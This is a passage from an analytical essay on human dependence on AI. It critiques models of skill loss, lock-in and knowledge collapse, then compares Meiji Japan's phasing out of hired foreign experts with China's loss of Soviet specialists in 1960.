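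Working alone earns a person her skill, *s*, so the best expert earns 1. Working with AI earns everyone the same amount, *b*. If *b* is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60 percent of an expert's. Skill grows at the speed λ(1 − *s*) while a person works alone, and fades at the speed λ*s* while she uses AI. If *x* is the share of people who use AI and *m* is the average skill of those who don't, then

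d*x*/d*t* = *r* × *x*(1 − *x*)(*b* − *m*),

where *r* sets how fast people respond. AI use spreads whenever it earns more than the average person working without it.

In a population of experts, *m* is 1, so AI use spreads only if *b* is greater than 1. Suppose instead that everyone has forgotten how to work alone, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using AI. She earns almost nothing at first and may give up at any time, but the longer she lasts, the more she relearns and the more attractive her example becomes. Independent work spreads if each holdout wins over more than one other person, on average, before she gives up. That happens only if her average skill while holding out is greater than *b*.

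In a simplified version of the model, the return threshold is the average skill of the holdouts. If they give up at a steady rate *k* and relearn at rate λ, that average is λ/(λ + *k*). At Lambiotte's default settings, λ is 0.2 and *k* is about 0.5, which gives 0.29. The exact threshold is higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

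Experts therefore adopt AI only when *b* rises above 1, but AI users return to working without it only when *b* falls below 0.32. Between these values, both ways of working are stable. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold to 0.49, so training people who want to return would make it easier for them. The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same kind of loop a month earlier in a closely related model. As the researchers slowly raised the benefit of AI, the simulated people kept working alone until it reached about 0.925, when nearly all of them switched to AI. When the researchers lowered the benefit again, people kept using AI until it fell to about 0.325.

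Their model includes an opposing force, which they call crowding. Work done with AI tends to look alike, so it loses value as more people produce it. In the simplest version of the model, two stable outcomes are possible only if

*h*(1 − *η*) − *c* > 8*m*.

In this condition, *h* is the value of a fully skilled person's unaided work, *η* is the lowest level to which skill can fall, *c* is the strength of crowding, and *m* is here the rate at which people switch for no particular reason. The left side is how strongly skill loss draws people toward AI minus how strongly crowding drives them away. In the example with the loop, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.016, so the effect of skill loss easily dominates. AI with more varied output can make dependence harder to reverse, because people have less reason to work alone when AI work is less uniform.

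Frigerio and colleagues also found that the lock-in weakens when people rarely change how they work, because those who work alone then have time to become highly skilled. But the population then splits into highly skilled people and dependent ones.

### A temporary price cut

Lambiotte used the model to study how long an advantage must last to leave people dependent. In this version, people also occasionally try the other way of working at random, because a population without AI users would otherwise have nobody to copy. Few people used AI when *b* was 0.6. Lambiotte raised *b* to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6.

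After 15 time units of the higher benefit, all 20 simulated populations went back to working mostly alone. After 16 units, 30 percent of them stayed with AI, and after 17 units all of them did. If people reconsidered their habits about once a week, a fifteen-week price cut would have no lasting effect, but a seventeen-week cut would leave the population dependent on AI even after the old price returned. Faster forgetting shortens the time needed for lasting dependence, which fell from about 37 units to 11 across the forgetting speeds that Lambiotte tried.

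The people in these simulations could relearn quickly. At the default settings, someone who worked alone would regain half of full skill in about three and a half weeks and 95 percent in fifteen weeks. They stay dependent because whoever returns to unaided work first earns almost nothing for a while. If an authority made everyone work unaided for fifteen weeks and then lifted the rule, AI-assisted work at 0.6 would be worth less than their own, and most of them would have no reason to return to it.

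That remedy fails once *b* exceeds 1. The best possible expert earns 1, so the first person to try AI earns more than all of her colleagues, and they copy her. A population working entirely without AI is therefore unstable, however skilled its members are. AI work loses value as it spreads, and if this crowding is strong, some people can keep working without AI, but only while *b* stays fairly close to 1.

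A superintelligent AI would presumably push *b* far above 1. Suppose *b* is 5 and a government taxes AI use. Without crowding, a tax of just over 4 would keep a population of experts from adopting AI. Once they had adopted it and lost their skills, the tax would have to exceed 4.68 to bring them back. Skill loss accounts for only the last 0.68. The rest reflects what people give up by refusing a much better tool, which they would give up even if they had kept all their skills.

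Recovery also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Lambiotte modeled populations that started with 70 percent of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Those with more of their skill among people who still worked alone returned to independent work, while the others ended with everyone using AI. A given amount of skill contributed about three times as much to a return when it was held by people working alone as when it was held by AI users, whose skill kept fading. A country that wanted to be able to return to independent work would therefore do better to have some people who never use AI for the work than to spread the same amount of skill evenly.

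Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so its thresholds are not estimates for any real population. Lambiotte assumes that people are identical, meet at random and never think ahead, and that AI is equally useful to novices and experts. When experts instead benefit more than novices, the range of *b* with two stable outcomes narrows from a width of 0.24 to as little as 0.05.

### How long relearning takes

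The most alarming claims about recovery come from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. Their model resembles Huang and Vishnoi's, with the addition of social pressure. With *K* for the AI's capability, the equations are

d*s*/d*t* = α(*s* + ε)(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*) − β*sp*

d*p*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *s*)*p*(1 − *p*) + δ*p*²(1 − *p*)

The speed of learning is α and the speed of forgetting is β. The learning term grows with *s* because people learn faster if they already know something, as when knowing algebra helps a student learn calculus. The small number ε, which Park, Kim and Han set at 0.01, represents the schools and training that let people start again from nothing. γ sets how fast delegation grows when AI is more capable than people, and δ sets how fast it grows when many others are delegating.

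Park, Kim and Han simulated groups of 100 people using AI with different levels of capability, *K*. Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when *K* was 0.85, at 0.162 when *K* was 0.90 and at 0.045 when *K* was 0.95. They place a critical threshold near *K* = 0.85, where skill drops most steeply. When they varied the other settings, the threshold was between 0.82 and 0.92.

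The threshold of 0.85 depends on how skilled people are when AI arrives, and on chance. It does not appear in the equations, where the skilled outcome stays stable for every *K* below 1. The simulated people began with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 was already better than they were, and random fluctuations pushed some of them over the boundary. In another calculation, Park and colleagues started from a skill of 0.95 with 2 percent delegation, and skill stayed near 1 for every *K* below 1.

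They estimate *K* for real models by dividing a model's benchmark scores by those of human experts. This gives an average of 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They cap each ratio at 1, so *K* can't show when a model outperforms the experts.

Park and colleagues also describe lost skill as nearly irrecoverable, writing that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. They reason that someone with no skill relearns at the speed αε, so recovery takes roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. With α at 0.05, as in their simulations, this is roughly 2,000 time units.

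That estimate takes the speed at the very beginning, when learning is slowest, and applies it to the entire recovery. In their own equation learning speeds up as skill returns, much as savings grow with compound interest. If people delegate nothing, the skill equation becomes

d*s*/d*t* = α(*s* + ε)(1 − *s*),

and the time it takes to get from nothing to a skill of *s* is

*t* = ln[(*s* + ε) / (ε(1 − *s*))] / (α(1 + ε)).

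For half of full skill, this gives about 4.6/α. With α at 0.05, people would need about 92 time units instead of 2,000.

In the paper's sensitivity runs, too, recovery time was not proportional to 1/ε. Recovery took 77.8 time units with ε at 0.01 and 28.0 with ε at 0.25, so a 25-fold increase in ε shortened it only 2.8-fold.

Skill loss and recovery take about the same time. At the baseline values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who delegate everything fall from 99 percent of full skill to 1 percent in 153 time units. If they then delegate nothing, they return to 99 percent in 168 time units.

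In this model, people are trapped mainly because they keep delegating, and much less because they can't relearn. Someone who delegates everything learns nothing, however large ε is, and she has a reason to keep delegating while the AI is better than she is. If *K* is greater than 1, that reason never disappears, because the AI would still be better even if she had full skill.

The length of 4.6/α in years is unclear, because the simulations don't define their time unit in days or years and the one estimate of α from real data is hard to take literally. Park and colleagues estimated α at 0.013 from two decades of mathematics scores on PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. If that is a yearly rate, regaining half of full skill would take about 350 years. But in the same calculation, the average fifteen-year-old in 2003 had a skill of 0.64 after about ten years of school, so the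 estimate can't be the speed at which people learn mathematics.

The PISA data are also a weak test of the model. They cover 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period, so Park and colleagues used the share of people with internet access as a proxy for delegation. Their model fits the scores closely with only three adjustable parameters, and scores fell more where more people were online. But using the internet is very different from having an AI do one's mathematics, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic, new curricula and social change may also have lowered scores.

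Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, which can't show whether skill falls gradually or suddenly. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the two stable outcomes or the threshold, and they ask readers to treat the threshold as a hypothesis.

Park and colleagues' simulations of compulsory practice don't depend on the recovery claim. With *K* at 0.9, people ended with a skill of 0.159 without compulsory practice, and 0.305 if they had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. The researchers accurately call this a 92 percent gain, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, people had to do 40 percent of their tasks unaided.

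### Knowledge as a by-product

In the models so far, people gain or lose skill through their own practice. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) adds what people learn from one another. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and knowledge of one's own circumstances.

A gardener growing tomatoes on an allotment needs general knowledge, such as how blight spreads, and knowledge specific to her plot, such as how it drains. While studying her own plot, she also learns a little about blight and tells her neighbours. They do the same, and together they build up a stock of general knowledge, although each of them was only trying to grow their own tomatoes.

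Suppose an AI system now tells each gardener when to plant, water and spray on her own plot. The advice is good, so she sensibly investigates less, and she and her neighbours learn less from each other. As their general knowledge of gardening shrinks, her own investigations become harder to interpret and less worthwhile, so she investigates even less.

An example with made-up numbers shows how a threshold can arise. Suppose a tenth of the gardeners' general knowledge goes out of date every year, and without AI they could replace up to a fifth of it. They can keep up if AI cuts their investigations by less than half, but if it cuts them by more than that, their knowledge shrinks every year until none is left.

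Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, a community can settle either with plenty of general knowledge or with none, an outcome they call "knowledge collapse". As AI recommendations become more accurate, more starting points lead to collapse. Above a certain accuracy, every community collapses, however much knowledge it started with. This happens even though each person makes better decisions with the AI's advice than without it. In the long run, people are best off with recommendations of intermediate accuracy.

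The paper therefore proposes making AI recommendations deliberately less precise, so that people still have a reason to find things out for themselves, and works out the best such policy over two periods. One reason to divide a policy into two periods is that the model has two stable outcomes. A permanent cap on accuracy might preserve a knowledgeable community's knowledge but be too weak for a community already sliding toward collapse. That community might first need a moratorium on AI recommendations to rebuild enough knowledge for the cap to work. Either measure would be hard to enforce, because everyone would get better advice today by evading it.

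One objection is that real generations overlap, whereas people in the model live for a single period and pass on only the knowledge their community has pooled. A gardener who learned before AI arrived may keep her plot for another forty years and teach her grandchildren, so knowledge would decline more slowly than in the model and people would have longer to notice. But her generation's competence could also hide the problem, because the allotments would look well tended while the younger gardeners learned nothing. After her generation stopped gardening, the community's knowledge would fall to the same level as in the model, but later.

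Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that generates knowledge by itself. General knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but their other conclusions hold as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human effort. Superintelligent AI might be a perfect substitute. Knowledge could then keep growing without any human contribution, and people would get better advice than before but have no practice at finding things out themselves.

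### Recovery

All five models have two stable outcomes only while AI stays below some limit. Huang and Vishnoi's limit is the best possible performance, Park and colleagues' is full human skill, and Acemoglu and colleagues' is a level of accuracy. For Lambiotte and for Frigerio and colleagues, it is roughly what a full expert earns. Above the limit, the skilled or knowledgeable outcome is no longer stable, so experts would drift into dependence as novices do, and they would drift back after any recovery unless something kept restraining them. The results about lock-in and small differences at the start therefore apply best to AI that is slightly worse than the best experts. To avoid dependence on superintelligent AI, people would have to keep refusing something better for as long as it was available.

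In all four models of individual skill, relearning is possible for anyone with a little skill left. If a person with 1 percent of full skill gives up AI completely, and the learning rate is 1 in each model, she regains half of full skill after 3.9 time units in Park and colleagues' model, 5.6 in Huang and Vishnoi's, and 0.7 in Lambiotte's. Lambiotte's model uses the same learning formula as Frigerio and colleagues' model, which assumes that people learn fastest when they know least. The other two models assume that people with little skill learn slowly because they have little to build on. The papers contain no measurements that could show which assumption is right, which matters to anyone planning to reverse a dependence.

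Park and colleagues base their forgetting rates on studies that measured how far skills had declined but did not follow people as they relearned them. As preliminary evidence about recovery, they cite students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers. But those students' scores had not dropped, so they had no loss to recover from.

The models also leave out the people and institutions that make relearning possible, so they can't show what happens when teachers retire or training colleges close. Park and colleagues come closest with ε, which represents the training programmes, documents and apprenticeships they recommend protecting. But their equations keep ε constant however long people delegate, while a real college would probably not survive a generation without students. By the formula above, each tenfold cut in ε adds only about 2.3/α to the recovery time, so even a society that had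 lost nearly all its teachers would recover fairly soon. That is hard to believe for surgery or nuclear engineering, which suggests that the equation is least reliable for the losses that would matter most.

In a direct test, experimenters would teach people a skill, let them delegate it to AI for different lengths of time, then remove the AI and measure how quickly they relearned the skill. They would then offer the AI again and record who went back to it. Park and colleagues identify recovery after the AI is withdrawn as one of two observations that could distinguish their model from theories of gradual decline, but none of the five papers reports such a test.

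## How Japan and China ended their reliance on foreign experts

The models of skill loss leave out teachers, colleges and governments, which matter a great deal when a whole country tries to stop relying on experts. Japan in the late nineteenth century and China in the 1950s both brought in foreigners for work that hardly anyone at home could do. Japan let its foreign experts go contract by contract over about twenty-five years. China lost its Soviet specialists within weeks when the Soviet government recalled them in the summer of 1960. Both countries later did most of the work themselves.

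### Japan's hired foreigners

In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogunate, the military government that had ruled Japan for more than 250 years, and took power in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. Western powers had imposed treaties that restricted Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts, and the new government hoped to get rid of those treaties by becoming the Western powers' equal. It wanted railways, lighthouses, a navy and a sound currency quickly, so it hired foreigners to show it how to create them.

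Historians count Japan's foreign employees differently. Borriello, in *The oyatoi gaikokujin (御雇い外国人) and the Modernization of the Educational System*, gives a conservative total of 1,500 to 2,000. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, combined two directories and traced 2,936 people. Of the 2,690 hired by the end of 1890, 42 percent were British, and Americans, French, Chinese and Germans made up most of the rest. They stayed about three years on average. The number on the government's payroll peaked in the mid-1870s at a little over 500.

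A quarter of them worked for the Ministry of Public Works, which ran the railways, telegraphs, lighthouses, mines and shipyards. The army and navy employed about a tenth, the Ministry of Education slightly fewer, and private employers 39 percent. The table gives Uemura's figures for the main occupations.

| Occupation | People hired by 1890 | Average monthly pay (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 992 | 119 |
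| Teachers | 585 | 206 |
| Engineers | 380 | 310 |
| Office staff and advisers | 189 | 253 |
| Doctors | 55 | 345 |

These salaries were enormous by Japanese standards. A skilled Western worker earned six to thirteen times as much as a Tokyo stonemason, whose trade was among the better paid. By comparison, British textile workers who went to Norway in the 1860s earned only about one and a half times the local wage. By 1890 the Ministry of Public Works had paid its foreign employees roughly 5 million yen, a quarter of what all employers had paid foreigners. The true totals are higher because the directories miss many people hired after 1880.

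The foreigners' work changed as the Japanese learned. Skilled workers were the largest group until about 1880, but engineers outnumbered them by 1883. Uemura suggests that the country first needed people to install imported machines and keep them running, and that once Japanese workers could do that, it needed people who could choose and adapt more advanced machines. The number of teachers also grew, though many taught English and other subjects that had little to do with industry.

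Japan's Ministry of Finance, for example, employed 27 foreigners in 1874, according to Ericson's *Western "Money Doctors" in Early Meiji Japan*. It still had at least ten at the end of the 1870s, but only two in 1889 and none in 1893.

### Contracts and control

The foreigners worked on fixed-term contracts under Japanese officials, who could decide at each renewal whether they still needed the person. In 1874 the Ministry of Finance let the contract of one American adviser, Samuel Williams, run out. It had also meant to drop George Williams, a customs expert who earned 10,000 dollars a year. But the ministry was revising its tax laws, and officials wrote that losing him then would be a "hindrance", so they kept him for another year.

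Japanese officials also turned down advice. The ministry's best-known foreigner was Alexander Shand, a Scottish banker who earned up to 500 yen a month, as much as some of the country's highest officials. He wrote Japan's first manual of Western bank bookkeeping and taught for three years in the ministry's school, which produced 341 graduates in five years. In 1876 the government decided to let banks issue notes that holders could not exchange for coin. Shand objected that this might cause inflation and recommended a central bank instead. The head of the currency bureau overruled him because the government was replacing the samurai's stipends with bonds and needed banks that would accept the bonds as capital. Ericson notes that Shand turned out to be right about inflation.

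The officials may have made the wrong decision, but it was their own. They knew what they wanted from the banks, understood Shand's objection and could go ahead without his approval. The ruler who had stopped reading accounts could do none of this when dealing with his treasurer.

### The railways and the mint

Inoue Masaru, who took charge of Japan's railways in 1871, had secretly left the country in the 1860s with four other young samurai to study in Britain. At first he depended on British engineers, who built the line between Tokyo and Yokohama that opened in 1872 and the lines that linked Kobe, Osaka and Kyoto by 1877. Meanwhile, he hired Japanese who had studied abroad, and he trained others inside the railway. As they took over, the number of highly paid Westerners fell and the railway had less need for officials whose only skill was talking to them, according to Kashihara in *Meiji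 Modernizers*.

By 1880 Inoue's engineers had built a line from Kyoto to Otsu, including a mountain tunnel, without foreign supervision. The main line from Tokyo to Kobe was finished in 1889, and a line over the mountains to the Sea of Japan followed in 1893. Foreigners stayed longest where the engineering was hardest. A British engineer, Richard Francis Trevithick, supervised construction of the first Japanese-built locomotive, completed in 1893. The railways continued to import most of their locomotives for years afterwards, so Japan still depended on foreign factories for equipment well after it could run a railway without foreign staff.

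Japanese engineers took over the mint faster than the railways. The mint opened in April 1871 with imported machinery and foreign experts, and in August 1874 Endō Kinsuke, another of the five who had gone to Britain, ended many of the Westerners' contracts. Kashihara attributes this to how quickly the Japanese engineers had mastered the work. Mint staff practice the same processes every day, while railway engineers face a different river or mountain on each new line.

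The foreign experts had a reason to teach badly, since a good teacher would soon be out of a job, but many taught well anyway. They could find work at home or in other countries, and the Japanese could learn what a secretive employee left out in other ways, such as by sending students abroad.

### Training the replacements

Japan's government founded the Imperial College of Engineering largely to replace its foreign engineers with cheaper Japanese ones. According to *Seeking employment during Japan's early industrialisation* (Wada, 2024), the college opened in 1873 under a Scottish principal, Henry Dyer, and taught subjects such as civil engineering, telegraphy and mining in a six-year programme. Most early students paid nothing and promised to work for the Ministry of Public Works for seven years. The first 23 students graduated in 1879, and the government sent 11 of them to Britain in 1880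 for further study.

Opponents of the college had complained that Japan had no industry for its graduates to work in. Yamao Yōzō, the official behind the college, replied that "if you create people, they will find industry". He was right in the end, but the early graduates struggled to find work. The ministry's budget shrank before any of them finished, and in 1882 it released its students from their seven years of service because it could not promise them jobs. Hikomatsu Iwasaki, who graduated in mechanical engineering in 1883, could not find work until a personal contact got him into the navy's shipping bureau. Chōkurō Kadono, who qualified as a railway engineer in 1891, could not find a job either and left for the United States. When he came back in 1896, after the economy had improved, several employers wanted him.

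Private firms often could not afford an engineer or did not know what to do with one. A cement works at Onoda had none in 1883, and its manager feared the cost of having a government engineer visit. In many factories the foremen hired, trained and paid the workers, and they guarded their methods. One engineer who worked at a shipyard between 1903 and 1910 remembered that new graduates could only go about "quietly patrolling the factory". Most students also came from samurai families, who thought government service honourable and manufacturing beneath them.

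Japan had only 86 engineers in 1880, all of them in government service, and fewer than 500 in 1890. Wada relies partly on memoirs by men who later did well and may have exaggerated their early struggles or left out colleagues who never recovered. But the ministry's own decisions confirm that it had trained more engineers than it could use.

The government could afford this because a new graduate of the college earned at most 30 yen a month in government service, about a tenth of the average foreign engineer's pay. Even if a young engineer worked slowly and made mistakes, replacing a foreigner with him saved a great deal of money, which gave Japan a financial reason as well as a political one to end its dependence.

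### The last to leave

Foreigners stayed longest in diplomacy. Those at the Foreign Ministry served 8.6 years on average, compared with 2.0 in private firms, although Uemura could find the length of service for only about ten people at the ministry. Alexander von Siebold, a German who had come to Japan as a boy, worked for the government for four decades. In 1894 he helped negotiate the treaty with Britain that brought foreigners under Japanese courts from 1899. A Japanese graduate could learn to build bridges in six years, but Siebold's familiarity with European officials was harder to acquire.

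Teachers also stayed after most of the craftsmen had left, and in the early 1890s they made up more than 60 percent of the foreign teachers, technical staff and office workers in the official statistics. Shand had left in 1877. From 1899 he helped Japan borrow money in London, partly through a former student who later became finance minister, but by then his role was much like that of a foreign banker working for any other country.

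### Soviet specialists in China

The Communists who took power in China in 1949 could not choose among suppliers as Japan had done, because Western countries restricted trade with them. They turned to the Soviet Union, which agreed to help build 291 large industrial plants by 1967, and to its European allies, which agreed to supply about a hundred smaller ones. These totals come from the CIA's *Dependence of Communist China on the Soviet Bloc for Industrial Development* (1961), a secret assessment finished a few months after the Soviet withdrawal. By then about half of the plants were complete.

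China's premier, Zhou Enlai, counted about 11,000 Soviet experts who had worked in the country by October 1959. China had also sent about 7,000 students to the Soviet Union and 8,000 people to train in Soviet factories. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet history bitterly hostile to Mao Zedong, adds that Moscow gave China 24,000 sets of technical documents almost free, including plans for 1,400 large plants. In 1960 the plants built with Soviet help produced nearly 40 percent of China's steel, 80 percent of its trucks and more than 90 percent of its tractors.

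The CIA estimated that Chinese heavy industry grew by 31 percent a year between 1952 and 1959, and that it would have grown by 21 percent a year without outside help. This rough calculation assumed that half of the increase in output had come from foreign machinery and advice.

China already needed fewer advisers than before. Early Soviet teams had included foremen and even welders, but by 1960 Chinese workers could do those jobs, and the country mainly lacked senior consultants and teachers for its research institutes. According to Chinese officials, China made 60 percent of its new machinery in 1957 and about 90 percent in 1960. The CIA pointed out that much of the increase consisted of simple machines for farms and small factories.

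Chinese managers also became more willing to ignore the advisers. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise and collectivise the country rapidly, and officials began to treat following technical rules as timid. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, Soviet engineers protested that power stations were overloading their equipment and that two factories were skipping required tests on insulators for high-voltage lines. The Soviets had an obvious interest in blaming the Chinese for every accident. But the CIA, which had no reason to defend Soviet engineers, also reported that some large Chinese generators ran far below their rated capacity, and blamed inexperienced managers under pressure to meet quotas.

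China, like Japan, could overrule its experts. Their advice never became a decision merely because they were the only people who understood the machinery.

### The break of 1960

Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's military research, wrote to Mao on 3 July 1960 about how to manage with less Soviet help. In *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)*, Nie (1960) complained that Moscow had been withholding technology for more than a year, and that in defence "the door has already been shut". He granted that Soviet designs and equipment had helped China learn quickly in the early 1950s, but thought they had also encouraged a psychology of dependence. He proposed that China ask for what the agreements promised without pressing for it, and request few new experts, because the Soviet Union would no longer send good ones in important fields. He also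 wanted China to gather much more technical information from capitalist countries.

Two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he was withdrawing the specialists. He gave his reasons in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960), which he sent to East Germany's ruling party on 18 July. About 1,500 specialists were then in China. He complained that they could no longer do their jobs because the Chinese were pressing political propaganda on them and dismissing their advice as outdated. He also wrote that Moscow had offered to bring specialists home in 1956 and 1958, and that both times China had asked to keep them.

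A few years later, in an open quarrel with Moscow, the Chinese Communist Party accused the Soviet Union of recalling 1,390 experts within a month, tearing up 343 contracts and cancelling 257 joint scientific projects. The CIA likewise concluded that the Soviets had initiated the withdrawal, and that Khrushchev presumably wanted to remind China of its dependence. It thought the withdrawal went much further than Beijing had expected.

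Khrushchev and the Chinese party reported similar numbers of specialists, and all three accounts agree that Moscow ordered the withdrawal. They disagree about who made it necessary. China had plainly begun to prepare for independence, and Nie would have let many of the experts go when their terms ended. But China had not chosen the date, and it lost unfinished plants, spare parts and designs along with the advisers. The break was therefore partly imposed on China, whereas Japan had ended each contract when it chose to.

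### What stalled and what China finished

The damage depended on what each industry still lacked. China knew how to make steel and generate electricity, but it could not yet build the largest rolling mills and generators. In electronics it had good factories but relied on others for new designs. For warships, jet aircraft, missiles and nuclear weapons it needed both designs and equipment. Smaller gaps also caused problems. China mined more tungsten ore than any other country, but its factories apparently needed Soviet tungsten wire to make electron tubes, and the CIA thought they were a year or two from producing enough of their own.

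The CIA expected China to keep its existing steel mills running and eventually to finish the steel plants begun with Soviet help. It forecast longer breakdowns across industry as a whole for lack of spare parts, and it thought China would have to cancel or delay many of its advanced projects. It predicted that submarine building would stop for two or three years. It also expected China to give up its plan to build large jet aircraft at Xi'an. China kept the plan, but the first bomber built there, a copy of a Soviet design, did not fly until December 1968.

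The nuclear programme recovered faster. In 1957 the Soviet Union had promised China a sample atomic bomb, and in June 1959 it refused to deliver the bomb or its plans. But by the summer of 1960 it had supplied a research reactor, trained Chinese physicists at its institute in Dubna, and provided most of the equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. After the specialists left, Chinese engineers took more than three years to produce weapons-grade uranium there. A reactor for making plutonium, which was much further from completion in 1960, did not start operating until 1966.

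China exploded its first atomic bomb, made with uranium from Lanzhou, on 16 October 1964. The CIA had thought 1963 the most likely date if Soviet aid continued, and had declined to estimate how long a cut in aid would delay the bomb. If that date was realistic, the break delayed China by about a year. In June 1967 China tested a hydrogen bomb, for which it had never had a Soviet design. Nie had also suggested that China could put a satellite into space with ten years of hard work, and it launched its first in April 1970.

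The programme had advantages that most industries lacked. It had first claim on money, materials and talent, even during a famine. Several of its leading scientists had studied physics in the West. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, had a doctorate from Purdue University in Indiana, and Qian Sanqiang had worked in Paris. Chinese scientists kept what they had learned from Soviet experts and others after Moscow recalled its people.

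### Separating the withdrawal from the Great Leap

Chinese industry collapsed soon after the specialists left, and for years China's leaders blamed Khrushchev for much of it. The table compares the CIA's forecasts for 1965 with the official Chinese figures published later.

| | CIA estimate for 1960 | Forecast for 1965 with Soviet-bloc help | Forecast for 1965 without it | Official figure for 1965 |
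|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (million tons) | 12 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| Electricity (billion kilowatt-hours) | 58 | 195 | 150 | 68 |

The steel forecasts covered only large, modern mills, while the official figure covers all steel, so the true shortfall was larger than it looks. China did much worse than the CIA had expected it to do without Soviet support. The analysts thought losing that support would reduce industrial output in 1965 by about 25 percent, but electricity output was 65 percent below the forecast that assumed support would continue. Either other causes must account for much of the shortfall or the forecasts were far too optimistic, and probably both, since the analysts had started from China's own plans, which the Great Leap had inflated.

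The order of events also points to the Great Leap. The grain harvest fell sharply in 1959, and the famine, which killed tens of millions of people, had begun before Khrushchev recalled any Soviet advisers. Farming depended very little on them. Steel output fell by more than half in 1961, when the government was closing small furnaces and sending workers back to the land, but much of the steel from small plants had been poor. The withdrawal most clearly harmed advanced industries, where projects stalled because equipment never arrived, and it removed people who could have helped repair the damage from the Great Leap.

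*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2021), by the economists Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li, uses the break to compare the lasting effects of different kinds of Soviet help. Because of delays and the sudden end of the alliance, some planned projects received Soviet machinery and training, others received only machinery, and China had to complete the rest with its own technology. Plants that received both machinery and training performed better for decades, while the advantage from machinery alone soon faded. This is good evidence that people's know-how mattered more in the long run than the equipment, but the study compares plants inside one country, so it cannot show how China as a whole would have fared without the Soviet Union.

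In 1963 China bought a synthetic-fibre plant from Japan, and it ordered others from Western Europe. The CIA had expected it to be reluctant to buy whole factories from capitalist countries, and had known of only one such order, for a Danish cement plant whose location China would not reveal even to the supplier. In the 1970s China spent billions of dollars on foreign plants, including thirteen large fertiliser complexes from American, Japanese and European firms. These complexes produced ammonia, and the analysts had identified equipment for making it as one of China's main gaps in 1961. China had reversed its dependence on one supplier, and it now bought the most advanced equipment from several.

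### The four conditions in Japan and China

Both countries met the first condition, a standard people can reach, because the experts were people. Japan could turn a student into an engineer in six years. Railways and bombs kept improving while the learners caught up, but a latecomer could copy in a few years what the pioneers had taken decades to work out. Both countries also accepted worse work for a while, because a slow engineer or a smaller generator was good enough.

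Japan and China each had several sources to learn from. If British engineers would not explain something, Japan could ask Germans or Americans. Its army replaced French instructors with a Prussian one in the 1880s. China had fewer choices, but it kept its documents, trained workers and scientists, and other countries had the same knowledge as the Soviet Union.

Work could also continue in the meantime, because most people did not yet depend on the foreigners. Even in 1909, cottage industry accounted for half of Japan's industrial production, according to figures Wada cites. In China, a failed steel project was a heavy loss, but farming did not need Soviet engineers. The CIA left farming, mining, transport and light industry out of its study of China because they relied so little on outside help.

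The Japanese and Chinese governments both had the authority and determination to stop relying on foreign experts. They controlled their own police and armies, saw foreign help as temporary, and were prepared to make sacrifices for independence. Japan saved money by ending its reliance, and China's leaders were willing to impose great hardship on people who could not vote them out.

A superintelligent AI would remove the first condition for any work in which people still needed its full standard, because no country could train students to match it in the way that Japan trained students to match its British engineers. Lower costs also helped Japan, whose graduates cost a tenth as much as the foreigners, though it still found employing them difficult. A human graduate would probably cost more than the AI, so a government would have to pay people more for years to do worse work than the system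 they were replacing.

The other conditions would depend on how people had used the AI. A country that used it for a few advanced industries, and could still feed itself and run its hospitals without it, would be much like China in 1960. If AI also ran the farms and hospitals, nothing else could do that work while people learned it. Other countries could supply teachers only if some of those countries had kept people in practice at the work.

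Two successes are also little evidence of how often such attempts fail. Japan and China are famous partly because they succeeded, and both had strong governments, many literate people and long traditions of skilled craft. Egypt under Muhammad Ali, who ruled from 1805 to 1848, also hired European officers and engineers, built factories and sent students to France, but most of the factories had closed by the middle of the century. Historians disagree about whether the main cause was bad management, a lack of fuel or pressure from European powers. Japan and China both met all four conditions at least in part, so it is impossible to tell from their histories which conditions a country could do without.

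Japan and China were also learning new trades, not recovering ones they had forgotten. The Japanese had never built railways before the British came, and the Chinese had never enriched uranium. Both learned from people who practised these trades every day, which may be much easier than reviving a trade after its last practitioners have gone.

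## Skills that organisations and peoples lost, and what recovery took

A group can lose a skill even if the written instructions survive. A bread recipe may say to knead the dough until it is smooth, which is enough for someone who has felt smooth dough before. Anyone else has to ask a baker or learn by trial and error. If no bakers are left, trial and error is the only option, and nobody can tell from the recipe how many attempts it will take.

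The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing an atomic bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the designers unless they pass it on. If all design stopped for about two generations, a government that wanted the bomb again would have to reinvent much of it, even with the old diagrams in hand. Their argument challenges the common assumption that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the physics will remain in textbooks.

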